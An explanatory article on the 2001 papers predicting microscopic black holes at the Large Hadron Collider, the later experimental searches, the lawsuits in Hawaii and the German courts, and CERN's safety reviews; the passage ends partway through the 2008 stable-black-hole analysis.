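# The 2001–2002 papers predicting black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety debate that followed

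## How the two papers predicted black holes at the LHC

In June 2001 two pairs of physicists calculated that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator then under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might make about one microscopic black hole every second. The prediction depended on the speculative idea that space has extra dimensions, which would make gravity at very short distances far stronger than anyone has measured. The physicists presented the prediction as an opportunity to study quantum gravity in a laboratory, but some of the public saw it as a threat. Opponents went to court to stop the machine, and CERN published reviews of its safety in 2003 and 2008.

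Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas posted *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* online on 19 June 2001, and *Physical Review D* published it the next year. Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg presented their results at a workshop on 30 May 2001 and posted *Black Holes at the LHC* on 27 June. *Physical Review Letters* published it in October. Both papers cover whether the collider would make black holes and how the holes would decay, but neither covers safety.

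The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and crosses them inside large detectors, including ATLAS and CMS. Its design energy is 14 TeV per proton collision. (One TeV is 1,000 GeV, and a proton at rest has a mass-energy of about 1 GeV.) In each collision, the quarks and gluons inside the protons, called partons, collide in pairs. Each parton usually carries only a small part of its proton's energy, so parton collisions with energies of 5 or 10 TeV are rare.

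### Why gravity might be strong at 1 TeV

Gravity between two elementary particles is negligible compared with the other forces. Its strength grows with energy and would match theirs at the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV in ordinary four-dimensional theory. That is nearly a million billion times the energy the LHC can reach. Physicists have long puzzled over why the Planck scale is so far above the few hundred GeV typical of the weak nuclear force, a question they call the hierarchy problem.

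Nima Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali offered an answer in 1998. They supposed that space has n extra dimensions, curled up to a size R, and that matter and every force except gravity stay on a three-dimensional surface, a "brane", inside the larger space. At distances below R, gravity would spread into all the dimensions and weaken as 1/r²⁺ⁿ. Beyond R, it could spread no further in the extra dimensions and would weaken as the usual 1/r². By the distances at which anyone has measured it, gravity would already have lost most of its strength to the extra dimensions. The true Planck scale could then be as low as 1 TeV, and would only appear to be 10¹⁹ GeV because gravity has been measured at longer distances. Giddings (2001), in *Black hole production in TeV-scale gravity*, puts the necessary R at around a millimetre for two extra dimensions and around 10 femtometres, roughly the width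 of an atomic nucleus, for six.

Lisa Randall and Raman Sundrum reached a similar result in 1999 with a different model. It has a single extra dimension, warped so that the energy scale changes with position along it, much as light loses energy when it climbs out of a gravitational field. On our brane, the Planck scale again falls to about a TeV. The term "TeV-scale gravity" covers both proposals.

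Nobody had evidence for TeV-scale gravity. Earlier colliders had ruled out a Planck scale below roughly 0.8 to 1.1 TeV, depending on the number of dimensions, so a scale of 1 TeV was only just possible. Theorists also had difficulty explaining, within models of this kind, why the proton is stable and where neutrinos get their masses. When Giddings asked roughly ten fellow theorists for odds, they gave TeV-scale gravity a 0 to 25 per cent chance and supersymmetry, the favourite, 25 to 100 per cent.

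Philip Argyres, Dimopoulos and John March-Russell had already discussed black holes in such a world in 1998, and Tom Banks and Willy Fischler had proposed in 1999 that black holes dominate collisions far above the Planck scale. The 2001 papers added a production rate for the LHC and a description of what its detectors would record.

### From two partons to a black hole

A black hole forms when enough energy is packed within a critical distance called the Schwarzschild radius. The surface at that radius is the event horizon, and nothing inside it can escape. In ordinary gravity, a mass of 5 TeV has a Schwarzschild radius of about 10⁻⁵⁰ metres, far too small for the LHC to reach. With a Planck scale of 1 TeV and ten dimensions (nine of space, one of time), the formula that Giddings and Thomas use gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. That is around a thousandth of the radius of a proton, and partons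 at the LHC pass that close to one another.

Both papers then use a geometric argument. Two partons approach each other with combined energy E, their paths offset by a distance b. If b is smaller than the Schwarzschild radius r of a black hole with mass-energy E, both partons end up inside the horizon and a black hole forms, however violent the rest of the collision is. The cross section, which sets how often a process happens, is therefore the area of a disc of radius r, or πr².

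This expression contains no small factors, whereas the cross section for producing an ordinary heavy particle includes factors for the weakness of the force involved. The radius also grows with energy (as the seventh root, in ten dimensions), so the cross section rises with energy, while those of other violent collisions fall. Dimopoulos and Landsberg put the typical cross section for colliding partons at 400 picobarns if the Planck scale is 1 TeV. A barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres, a picobarn (pb) is a trillionth of a barn, and a femtobarn (fb) is a thousandth of a picobarn.

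The last step is to go from collisions between partons to collisions between protons. Experiments have established how often a parton carries a given share of its proton's momentum, and both pairs of physicists add up the target area, πr², over every combination of partons with enough energy between them. To make a 5 TeV hole at a 14 TeV collider, two equally energetic partons must each carry 36 per cent of their proton's momentum, and a 10 TeV hole requires 71 per cent. Such partons are so rare that the number of holes falls steeply as mass increases, even though the target area grows.

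Both papers apply general relativity where nobody knows whether it holds, but they handle that problem differently. Giddings and Thomas counted only holes with a mass of at least five times the Planck scale. A hole that heavy has an entropy of about 27, which means, roughly, that it has enough internal states for a description in terms of heat and temperature to begin to make sense. They also assumed that all the energy of the two partons goes into the hole. Dimopoulos and Landsberg counted every hole from the Planck scale up. They acknowledged that the lightest ones would be "stringy", with complex properties, and presented their numbers as approximate.

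### How the holes would decay

In the mid-1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum effects near a black hole's horizon make it emit particles of every kind, with the spectrum of a hot body, and that this emission carries away its mass. The hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its radius, so it gets hotter as it shrinks. A hole with the mass of a star would glow too faintly to notice. A microscopic one at the LHC would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶ seconds, according to the very rough formulas in Giddings and Thomas. Nobody had observed this Hawking radiation, and Dimopoulos and Landsberg presented the LHC as the place for its first experimental test.

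Giddings and Thomas divide the short life of a hole into four phases:

- Balding. The new horizon is lopsided. It settles into a smooth, spinning shape by giving off gravitational waves and other radiation, at a cost of perhaps 15 per cent of the energy.
- Spin-down. Off-centre collisions produce fast-rotating holes, and the first Hawking radiation carries the rotation away. In four dimensions this takes about a quarter of the mass.
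- Schwarzschild. The hole no longer rotates, and it radiates most of what remains.
- Planck. When the mass has fallen to about the Planck scale the known equations fail. They expected the remnant to break up into a few very energetic particles.

A 10 TeV black hole would produce a distinctive burst of about 50 particles, each with an energy of 100 to 200 GeV, flying off in all directions. Hawking radiation favours particle species only by mass and spin, and most known species are quarks and gluons, which show up as jets, narrow sprays of particles. Jets would therefore carry about five times as much energy as leptons (electrons and their heavier relatives). Little energy would escape undetected. Ordinary high-energy jets would become rarer, because the most violent collisions would be hidden behind a horizon. The paper is subtitled "The End of Short Distance Physics" because beyond this point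 a more powerful collider would only make bigger black holes rather than probe shorter distances.

Dimopoulos and Landsberg wanted to use the bursts to count dimensions. They would add up the visible energy in each event to get the mass of the hole, sort the events into bins 500 GeV wide, and fit the energies of the electrons and photons in each bin to a thermal spectrum to get the temperature. With n extra dimensions, the temperature of a hole of mass M is proportional to M^(−1/(n+1)), so a plot of the logarithm of temperature against the logarithm of mass is a straight line, with a slope of −1/3 for two extra dimensions and −1/7 for six. In their simulations, the method recovered n almost exactly with a Planck scale of 1 TeV and 100 inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹) of data, a measure of the quantity of collisions that gives the number of events when multiplied by a cross section in fb. With a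 Planck scale of 3 TeV and six extra dimensions, the error on n was 2.5, because there were fewer holes to measure and the slopes for six and seven dimensions, −1/7 and −1/8, are similar.

### One a second, and two meanings of "1 TeV"

The headline rate is the production cross section multiplied by the LHC's integrated luminosity for a year, divided by the seconds of collisions in that year. Both pairs of physicists assumed that the LHC would deliver 30 fb⁻¹ a year, and a year of running contains roughly ten million seconds of collisions. The cross sections below are from Giddings and Thomas, for a Planck scale of 1 TeV in ten dimensions.

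| Holes heavier than | Cross section | Holes per year | Rate while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 TeV | 240,000 fb | 7.2 million | about 1 a second |
| 7 TeV | 8,900 fb | 270,000 | about 1 every 40 seconds |
| 10 TeV | 10 fb | 300 | about 3 a day |

Dimopoulos and Landsberg estimated more than ten million black holes a year, which is also about one a second. The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because the papers define the Planck scale differently. Both derive it from the strength of gravity in the full number of dimensions, but with different factors of 2 and π. According to an appendix in Giddings and Thomas, this makes their Planck scale 2.9 times the one in the other paper in ten dimensions.

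Because the two papers define the Planck scale differently, "a 5 TeV hole with a Planck scale of 1 TeV" describes two different objects. Its temperature is about 0.16 TeV by the formula in Giddings and Thomas and about 0.55 TeV by the one in Dimopoulos and Landsberg. Dimopoulos and Landsberg estimate the number of particles in a burst as the mass divided by twice the temperature, which gives around 15 particles for the cooler hole and four or five for the hotter one, too few to look much like thermal radiation. The lightest holes they count have masses only about a third of the Planck scale as Giddings and Thomas define it. Giddings objected to a later calculation by other physicists that used the same definition as Dimopoulos and Landsberg and the same 1 TeV minimum mass. He argued that such masses lie far outside the range where the black hole description is valid.

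### Objections

Within weeks, Mikhail Voloshin challenged the prediction, arguing that black hole production is exponentially suppressed, meaning that its probability contains a tiny exponential factor. Such a factor appears when quantum mechanics allows a process that classical physics forbids, such as a particle crossing a barrier higher than its energy. Giddings replied that classical physics does not forbid black hole production, because two partons that pass within the Schwarzschild radius must collapse under classical gravity.

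Voloshin also argued from the symmetry between a process and its reverse. A black hole almost never decays into just two energetic particles, so two particles should almost never make a black hole. Giddings answered that the time-reverse of a black hole is a white hole, a very different state, and that a black hole has many internal states in which the two particles can end up. He granted that such arguments need a better understanding of those states than anyone had.

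Later work supported Giddings on the central question of whether a horizon forms. In 2001 he could cite calculations only for exactly head-on collisions in four dimensions. He and Douglas Eardley then extended the result to off-centre collisions and more dimensions, as he recounts in *High-energy black hole production* (2007). They found that the trapped region forms before the partons meet, in a part of space where the geometry is well understood.

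The same line of work lowered the predicted rate of black hole production, because it showed that much of the collision energy may never enter the hole. The possible loss grows with the number of dimensions. If a hole keeps 60 or 70 per cent of the energy, making a 5 TeV hole takes two partons with a combined energy of 8.3 or 7.1 TeV, and such pairs are much rarer than pairs with 5 TeV. Giddings now estimated a cross-section of 180 to 1,800 fb, between 130 and 1,300 times smaller than in 2001. That meant one hole every ten minutes at the low end and one every minute at the high end, with beams about three times as intense as the earlier papers had assumed.

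Patrick Meade and Lisa Randall (2007), in *Black Holes and Quantum Gravity at the LHC*, went further and argued that the many-particle bursts were very unlikely to appear. A thermal black hole can form only if the wavelength of the colliding partons fits inside it. With six large extra dimensions, that requires a mass above about four times the Planck scale, and in the warped model about sixteen times. The partons need still more energy than this, because some is lost. Energetic partons are scarce, so nearly all the holes that form would be just above the threshold, where entropy is lowest and the burst smallest. Under generous assumptions, Meade and Randall found at most about 20 particles per event for a Planck scale of 0.9 TeV and about 10 for 1.9 TeV. They advised experimenters to look instead for pairs of jets or leptons at wide angles to the beam, which strong gravity should produce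 at lower energies.

Giddings fairly objected that it was pessimistic to treat the calculated minimum mass of a hole as its actual mass, since the hole could be heavier. But he agreed that the window for black holes at the LHC had narrowed. By 2007, then, even people who took TeV-scale gravity seriously no longer accepted the rate of one black hole a second.

### What ATLAS and CMS found

Neither detector has seen a black hole. The newest result on the many-particle bursts is the CMS Collaboration's *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026), which covers 138 fb⁻¹ of collisions recorded at 13 TeV from 2016 to 2018. CMS selected events with at least four energetic objects, spread around the beam rather than lined up back to back, and found no more of them than ordinary physics predicts. In models with large extra dimensions, this excludes thermally decaying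 black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV at 95 per cent confidence, depending on the number of dimensions, the Planck scale, and how much energy the hole loses. For non-rotating holes with two extra dimensions, the limit is 11.0 TeV if the Planck scale is 2 TeV and 10.4 TeV if it is 4 TeV.

The 2001 scenario is therefore ruled out. At the cross section in Giddings and Thomas, a sample of that size would contain about 33 million black holes above 5 TeV, and even the low estimate from 2007 would give about 25,000. Both figures assume 14 TeV collisions. At 13 TeV they would be lower by a factor of a few, but still far above zero.

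An earlier CMS search, *Search for black holes and sphalerons in high-multiplicity final states* (2018), had reached 10.1 TeV with about a quarter of the data. For one benchmark, CMS attributed 60 per cent of the improvement since then to updated estimates of how partons share a proton's momentum, the same input that dominated the predictions, rather than to experimental progress.

Lighter holes, close to the Planck scale, should behave more as Meade and Randall expected and break into two particles. Experimenters call these quantum black holes. In *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states* (2026), the ATLAS Collaboration looked for a single electron or muon recoiling against a jet, using 164 fb⁻¹ of data from 2022 to 2024. Raising the collision energy from 13 to 13.6 TeV roughly doubles the predicted production of black holes with a mass of 6 TeV and increases it about elevenfold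 at 10.5 TeV. Above 5 TeV, ATLAS expected 1.5 background events with an electron and 3.1 with a muon, and saw one and three. It ruled out quantum black holes below 8.6 TeV for two large extra dimensions, rising to 9.4 TeV for six, and below 7.2 TeV in the warped model. The earlier limits from 13 TeV data were 8.8 TeV for large extra dimensions and 6.3 TeV for the warped model, according to *Search for quantum black hole production in lepton+jet final states* (2023). A search for pairs of jets at 13 TeV had also set a limit of 9.4 TeV for six extra dimensions, as the ATLAS review *Exploration at the high-energy frontier* (2024) reports.

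CMS has also made the kind of angular measurement that Meade and Randall recommended. *Measurement of dijet angular distributions* (2026) compared the directions of jet pairs with theory at masses up to 8.3 TeV. The data generally agreed with theory, apart from small differences in shape, and CMS used them to set limits on extra dimensions and quantum black holes, among other things.

These limits exclude particular models but not TeV-scale gravity in general. A collider cannot make a black hole heavier than its collision energy, and near that energy it makes too few to detect. CMS, for instance, could not exclude models in which black holes form only at 11 TeV or above and the Planck scale is at least 5 TeV. In the models with the largest energy losses, it could not exclude even a Planck scale of 2 TeV if black holes start at 11 TeV. Meade and Randall had warned that nobody knows how far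 above the Planck scale black holes begin to form, so finding none limits that scale only indirectly. ATLAS assigned no theoretical uncertainty to its predicted signal because no established theory describes how quantum gravity acts on partons. Both experiments also look for the decay products of black holes. A black hole that did not evaporate would leave none, so the safety reviews had to address that case by other means.

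## Public fear and the lawsuits against the collider

The fear that a collider might make a black hole is two years older than the papers by Giddings and Thomas and by Dimopoulos and Landsberg. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who had studied physics and done cosmic-ray research at Berkeley. He was worried about black holes at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then about to start up at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In a reply printed with the letter, Frank Wilczek, a Princeton physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, said he did not find black holes credible. But he added that RHIC might conceivably make strangelets, hypothetical specks of a new form of matter that people feared could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the law professor Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*,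 thinks his remark set off the scare that followed. The *Sunday Times* ran a story on 18 July, and American media soon took it up.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review. They spent most of their effort on strangelets and made only a rough estimate for black holes. Gravity in RHIC's collisions was too weak to make a black hole by so many orders of magnitude that they thought it pointless to refine the numbers. They wrote that an accelerator powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous in this way was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, accused colleagues of caring more about public relations than objectivity when they discussed strangelets, but he agreed with the four reviewers about black holes.

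Wagner sued in San Francisco and New York to stop RHIC. The New York court dismissed his case because San Francisco was the proper place for it. The San Francisco court dismissed it too, but left him free to file again if he had new information. RHIC began running in 2000.

The 1999 estimate assumed that space has only three dimensions. The 2001 papers allowed for more, which removed physicists' simplest reassurance, that a collider could not make a black hole. But the papers gave no new reason to think that a black hole would do any harm if one were made.

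### First reactions in 2001

Giddings recalled that autumn that, soon after his paper with Thomas appeared online, a reporter asked him what would happen if Hawking was wrong and black holes did not evaporate. Giddings answered first that black holes should decay on general quantum grounds, whatever the details of Hawking's calculation, because they are heavy and have no conserved property to keep them stable. Second, cosmic rays already strike protons in the atmosphere with collision energies of up to about 400 TeV, far above the LHC's 14 TeV. Assuming a Planck scale of 1 TeV and a minimum black hole mass of 10 TeV, he estimated that cosmic rays of one typical energy would make roughly 100 black holes a year over the whole Earth, so if these were dangerous, people would not have survived.

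The second answer was weaker than it looked, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move very fast and could pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two opposing beams might be slow enough to stay. Giddings helped to address this problem in 2008.

In September, Landsberg (2001) made much the same case in *Blackholes*, a reply to a member of the public on Fermilab's website. He wrote that the holes would vanish before they could absorb anything, and that cosmic rays would be making them anyway. For more detail he recommended the 1999 Brookhaven review, which was an odd choice because his own paper had just undermined what the review said about black holes.

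On 11 September 2001 the *New York Times* carried a popular account of the research. Anders Sandberg, who later worked on how to assess such risks, linked to it the same day in *Black hole production* (2001), a message to an internet mailing list. He found the Giddings and Thomas paper interesting and "somewhat unsettling". The thought of making black holes on the planet left him "somewhat nervous", and he joked that he wanted his space colony now. These small episodes do not amount to public alarm, but they show that informed readers saw a safety question in the papers within weeks.

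### From curiosity to alarm

CERN's first safety study, in 2003, accepted that the LHC might make black holes and relied on Hawking radiation to make them evaporate. Critics therefore questioned whether this radiation exists. In 2004 William Unruh, a physicist known for work that supported Hawking's prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. Wagner cited their paper against CERN. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

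By then the estimate of one black hole a second had become news. Live Science opened its article *Despite Rumors, Black Hole Factory Will Not Destroy Earth* with the estimate, when CERN still planned to start the machine in 2007. The article also quoted the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, which warned that artificial black holes could "threaten all life on Earth" and proposed self-sustaining colonies elsewhere.

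Landsberg told Live Science that if Hawking was wrong, nearly all the black holes would leave the collider fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity. About ten of the ten million made in a year would stay, and each would need about 100 hours to absorb one proton. At that rate, absorbing a milligram of the Earth would take far longer than the age of the universe. But Landsberg assumed that the rate would not increase. Detailed calculations of the growth for CERN's 2008 review gave much shorter times in some models, though still hundreds of thousands of years.

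The best-known critic with a scientific career was Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen, a pioneer of chaos theory who had trained in immunology. In 2007 he wrote a paper based on his own reading of the Schwarzschild metric, the standard description of space and time around a non-rotating black hole. He calculated that black holes from the LHC might grow fast enough to end the world just over five years after the first full-energy collisions. According to Johnson, two major journals rejected his work, and CERN never formally answered it. Instead, CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. Nicolai and his colleague Domenico Giulini found that Rössler's argument was invalid and self-contradictory, and that it concerned only general relativity, with no logical connection to the physics of the LHC. The German particle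 physicists' committee also published a letter rejecting his claims.

The LHC has run close to its full energy since 2015, so Rössler's five-year period ended long ago. If the collider never made a black hole, though, this doesn't test his estimate of how fast one would grow.

CERN published its second safety review in June 2008. Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) reported that the laboratory hoped the review would settle the matter with the public, but it did not. In the last weeks before the collider started, members of the LHC team received death threats, and emails and phone calls demanding that they stop. A small Romanian party protested outside the European Commission's office in Bucharest. In India, a teenage girl distressed by television predictions of doomsday reportedly took her own life.

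It is hard to establish how many people were worried. In August John Ellis, a CERN theorist and co-author of the new review, told colleagues about a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. An online MSNBC survey in September suggested that many of its readers were not panicking, but such surveys include only people who choose to answer.

Ellis called the critics "nuts", and Brian Cox of the University of Manchester used a cruder word. Ellis told colleagues that the best answer was to get the machine working, since within a few weeks everyone would know that the reviewers were right. Johnson objects, correctly, that the black holes people feared would take years or much longer to grow, so a few weeks without incident would prove nothing. In any case, the protons that CERN sent round the ring on 10 September 2008 did not collide, and the first collisions came in November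 2009.

### The case in Hawaii

On 21 March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, Fermilab and CERN in the federal court in Honolulu. They asked the court to keep the LHC switched off until someone had shown it to be reasonably safe. The suit was aimed mainly at the American defendants. Fermilab helped to supply the collider's magnets, and the *Honolulu Advertiser* reported that Wagner believed an order against Fermilab and the Energy Department would shut the machine down. According to the law blog Conflict of Laws, one plaintiff told the *New York Times* that he did not know whether CERN would appear in court and had included it to save expense.

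The plaintiffs said the collider might end the world by producing a strangelet, a black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole). Only the black hole scenario drew on the 2001 papers. Wagner had sued over RHIC before those papers appeared, and he might well have sued over the LHC without them.

The plaintiffs based their case on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement for any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the human environment. They also invoked the European precautionary principle, but Judge Helen Gillmor rejected it at the hearing because it is not part of American law. The government submitted CERN's new safety review as evidence. Wilczek, whose letter had helped start the RHIC scare, joined Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson in filing a brief as outside experts.

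Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, sixteen days after the LHC started. Her order, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), found that the United States had too small a role in the LHC to make it a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction. The United States had paid $531 million towards a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9 per cent, and earlier courts had found that 10 per cent was too little to make a project federal. The country had also helped to build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets, and it was an observer without a vote on CERN's council.

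Gillmor did not rule on the physics. She acknowledged a disagreement among scientists that was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but held that Congress had not passed the Act to let federal courts settle it, and that policy objections belonged in the political process. That was little help to these plaintiffs, because a council of European governments made the decisions about the collider.

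The appeal court upheld the dismissal on 24 August 2010 for a different reason. To bring a case, a plaintiff must show a credible threat of harm, caused by the defendant, that a ruling could put right. The judges found that Wagner did not meet any of these requirements, according to the decision reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). His fear was speculative. The American government did not control the LHC, so its failure to write an impact statement could not have caused "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth". Since nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, an order would have changed nothing at CERN. The court did not discuss any of the scientific evidence, although calling the fear speculative was a judgement of sorts about the physics.

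### Strasbourg and the German courts

Rössler and other Europeans took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on 26 August 2008. They argued that the LHC put the citizens of every European Union country in grave danger. The court turned them down the same day, which left no time to examine the science.

The German courts examined the question in more depth. A German citizen living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the administrative court in Cologne for an emergency order. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to use its influence to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. The Cologne court refused on 8 September 2008, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected her appeals that November and December. Both courts found that the danger was not probable enough, and that the government had assessed the risk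 and acted within its discretion.

She then complained to Germany's constitutional court that the state had failed to protect her right to life. On 18 February 2010 the court declined to take up the complaint, but it gave its reasons at length (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). It did not require her to wait for the main case in Cologne to end, because the collider would probably reach the energies she feared before then, and if she was right, she would lose her rights permanently.

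The judges held that the greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act, and that a scientific project may go ahead only if current knowledge practically excludes an "apocalyptic" outcome. But the constitution does not oblige the state to disprove every warning by experiment. Citizens have to live with the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of human knowledge, because otherwise large experiments in basic physics would hardly be possible. Someone who claims that the state has failed in its duty must first give a coherent account of the danger.

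The court held that she had not done this. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. Most scientists who had studied the question rejected those assumptions. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report on the ruling, quotes the judges as saying she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come ...".

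This court came closer than any other to weighing the physics. It summarised the arguments from evaporation, cosmic rays and dense stars, and compared the standing of the two sides. It did not decide which side was right, because it considered that the government's job and thought judges should check only that the government had done it properly. A later petition also failed. The Cologne court rejected it in January 2011, and the Münster court rejected the appeal in October 2012.

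### Why judges struggle with such a case

Johnson wrote his study because no court had ruled on the merits and he doubted that any would. He wanted to work out how a judge could decide such a case if one had to. The first difficulty is finding an expert witness. The physics is so specialised that few people outside the field can assess it, and those inside it have careers that depend on colliders. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in experiments at CERN, which boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and Johnson believes this taught particle physicists to stand together against political threats. He questioned whether a court should admit their testimony at all.

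The usual tests for an injunction also fail here. A judge normally compares the harm of wrongly stopping a project with the harm of wrongly letting it continue, weighting each by its likelihood. If one of the harms is the end of the world, even a minute probability can outweigh any benefit. If that harm counts as infinite, any probability above zero is enough, and a judge would have to stop every experiment for which someone could imagine a catastrophe. The decision then depends on whether the probability is tiny or zero, which is the question a judge is least able to settle. Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge, had attempted such a calculation for RHIC in a 2004 book and found that the collider was probably not worth the risk. Ellis told his CERN audience that he found Posner "really worrying".

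Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists and their methods instead of the physics. They could ask how likely it is that the underlying theory is defective, the work contains mistakes, or the people responsible were careless or biased.

Much of the reply to him is in the German ruling. A court can check whether a government has consulted the available science, and whether a plaintiff can explain how the harm would happen, without understanding black holes. If "nobody has disproved it" were enough to win a case, anyone could stop any experiment. A stake in the LHC also does not give physicists a reason to hide a danger that would kill them too. Their careers are more likely to affect how hard they look for problems and how confident they sound.

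This reply works well against a claim as weak as Rössler's, but it is less convincing when the plaintiff's complaint is about the experts themselves. The woman from Zürich had objected that the German government adopted the majority view without checking it. The Bundesverfassungsgericht ruled that objection inadmissible and added that the government may rely on established science. The judges were therefore relying on a government that relied on physicists, many of whom had the stake in the collider that worried Johnson.

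## The safety reviews of 2003 and 2008

Between 1999 and 2008, physicists gave several reasons why a collider could not destroy the Earth with a black hole. At first they said no collider had enough energy to make one. When that became uncertain, they argued that any holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, and when critics questioned Hawking radiation, they pointed to the survival of old, dense stars. They also cited cosmic rays throughout, although the simple version of that argument has a gap.

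### Too little energy

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues wrote for Brookhaven in 1999, contains two short calculations about black holes. In the first, they assumed that all the energy of two colliding gold nuclei, about 10,000 GeV, ended up in a region about 10⁻¹⁷ metres in size, and divided the Schwarzschild radius for that energy by the size of the region. A black hole forms when this ratio reaches 1, and they got 10⁻²². Their formula and inputs give about 10⁻³³, so the printed figure errs on the side of caution. The second calculation, for the quantum effects of gravity between two particles, gave 10⁻³⁴.

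Both calculations assume ordinary four-dimensional gravity. If the Planck scale is instead 1 TeV, the equivalent of the second number reaches 1 when two partons collide with about 1 TeV of energy. RHIC's 200 GeV collisions still fall short of that energy, but many of the LHC's reach it. The 1999 reviewers had said that physicists should reconsider the question whenever a new machine reached higher energies.

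### Evaporation

A panel of six, the LHC Safety Study Group, reviewed the collider's safety for CERN in 2003. Its members were Jean-Paul Blaizot of the Saclay research centre near Paris, John Iliopoulos of the École Normale Supérieure, Jes Madsen of Aarhus, Graham Ross of Oxford, Hans Specht of Heidelberg and Peter Sonderegger, the only member from CERN. Their findings are in a 14-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Their formal subject was the LHC's runs with heavy nuclei, where strangelets were the natural concern, but they also considered black holes. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat" (quoted in Physics World).

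For black holes, the group relied on Hawking radiation, but Hawking's calculation has a known weak point. The wavelength of the escaping radiation shrinks without limit as one traces it back towards the horizon, so its energy soon passes the Planck scale, where nobody knows the laws of physics. Adam Helfer, a mathematician at the University of Missouri, argued in a 2003 review article that no one had properly solved this problem, and that there would be no compelling case for or against the radiation until physicists understood quantum gravity better. Unruh and Schützhold built a model in which a black hole might not radiate.

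Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, pointed out that that model has to break Lorentz invariance, the basic symmetry of special relativity. Such a violation is plausible at 10¹⁹ GeV, but experiments completely exclude it at TeV energies, which are the relevant ones in TeV-scale gravity. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, added that other derivations reach Hawking's result without using the troublesome wavelengths. They also repeated Giddings's more general argument from 2001 that such a heavy object should decay whatever the details of Hawking's calculation.

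These reasons are strong but all theoretical, so they could not satisfy someone who asked what would happen if the theory was wrong.

### Cosmic rays and the problem of speed

Cosmic rays offer evidence that does not depend on Hawking radiation. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, or 100 million GeV, to match a collision at the LHC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. They expected each of the LHC's two largest detectors to see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. On these figures, cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun. CERN's public summary page, *The safety of the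 LHC*, gives about a million for the Earth, ten times the review's figure.

Giddings's 2001 estimate that cosmic rays make roughly 100 black holes a year applied the same reasoning, but such holes might fly straight through the Earth. When a fast particle hits a stationary one, whatever they make must carry their momentum forward. The speed of a 14 TeV hole made by a cosmic ray would be within about a hundred-millionth of the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it would interact with matter only through gravity, and its reach would be about a thousandth of the width of a nucleus. Giddings and Mangano expected it to hit something about once while crossing the Earth. It would need to cross around three million kilometres of rock to slow down, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, and the Sun would not stop it either.

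At the LHC the two protons have equal and opposite momentum, so some products could be nearly at rest. The momenta of the two colliding partons rarely cancel exactly, so most black holes would still exceed the Earth's escape speed of 11 kilometres a second, but a few could stay. The Earth's survival is therefore little evidence about the safety of neutral, stable black holes from a collider. A similar difficulty had already arisen with strangelets. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described several ways a dangerous object could evade the cosmic-ray limits.

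### Assuming that the holes never evaporate

Giddings and Mangano set out to close this gap. They thought that black holes evaporate, but assumed that they do not and asked what would follow.

They began with charged holes. Most collisions that make a black hole would involve quarks, which carry electric charge, so most of the holes should be charged too. Physicists understand well how a charged object loses energy in matter, whatever is inside it. The Earth would stop a hole with a single unit of charge and a mass below about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. Since both bodies have survived for billions of years, charged holes cannot be dangerous.

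A hole could lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which the strong electric field around it creates pairs of particles and the hole absorbs the one in each pair with the opposite charge to its own. This mechanism depends on much the same quantum physics as Hawking radiation, and nobody has a consistent theory in which one works and the other fails. Giddings and Mangano still could not strictly rule out a hole that loses its charge but does not evaporate, because the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the horizon while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. They therefore assumed that every hole was stable and neutral.

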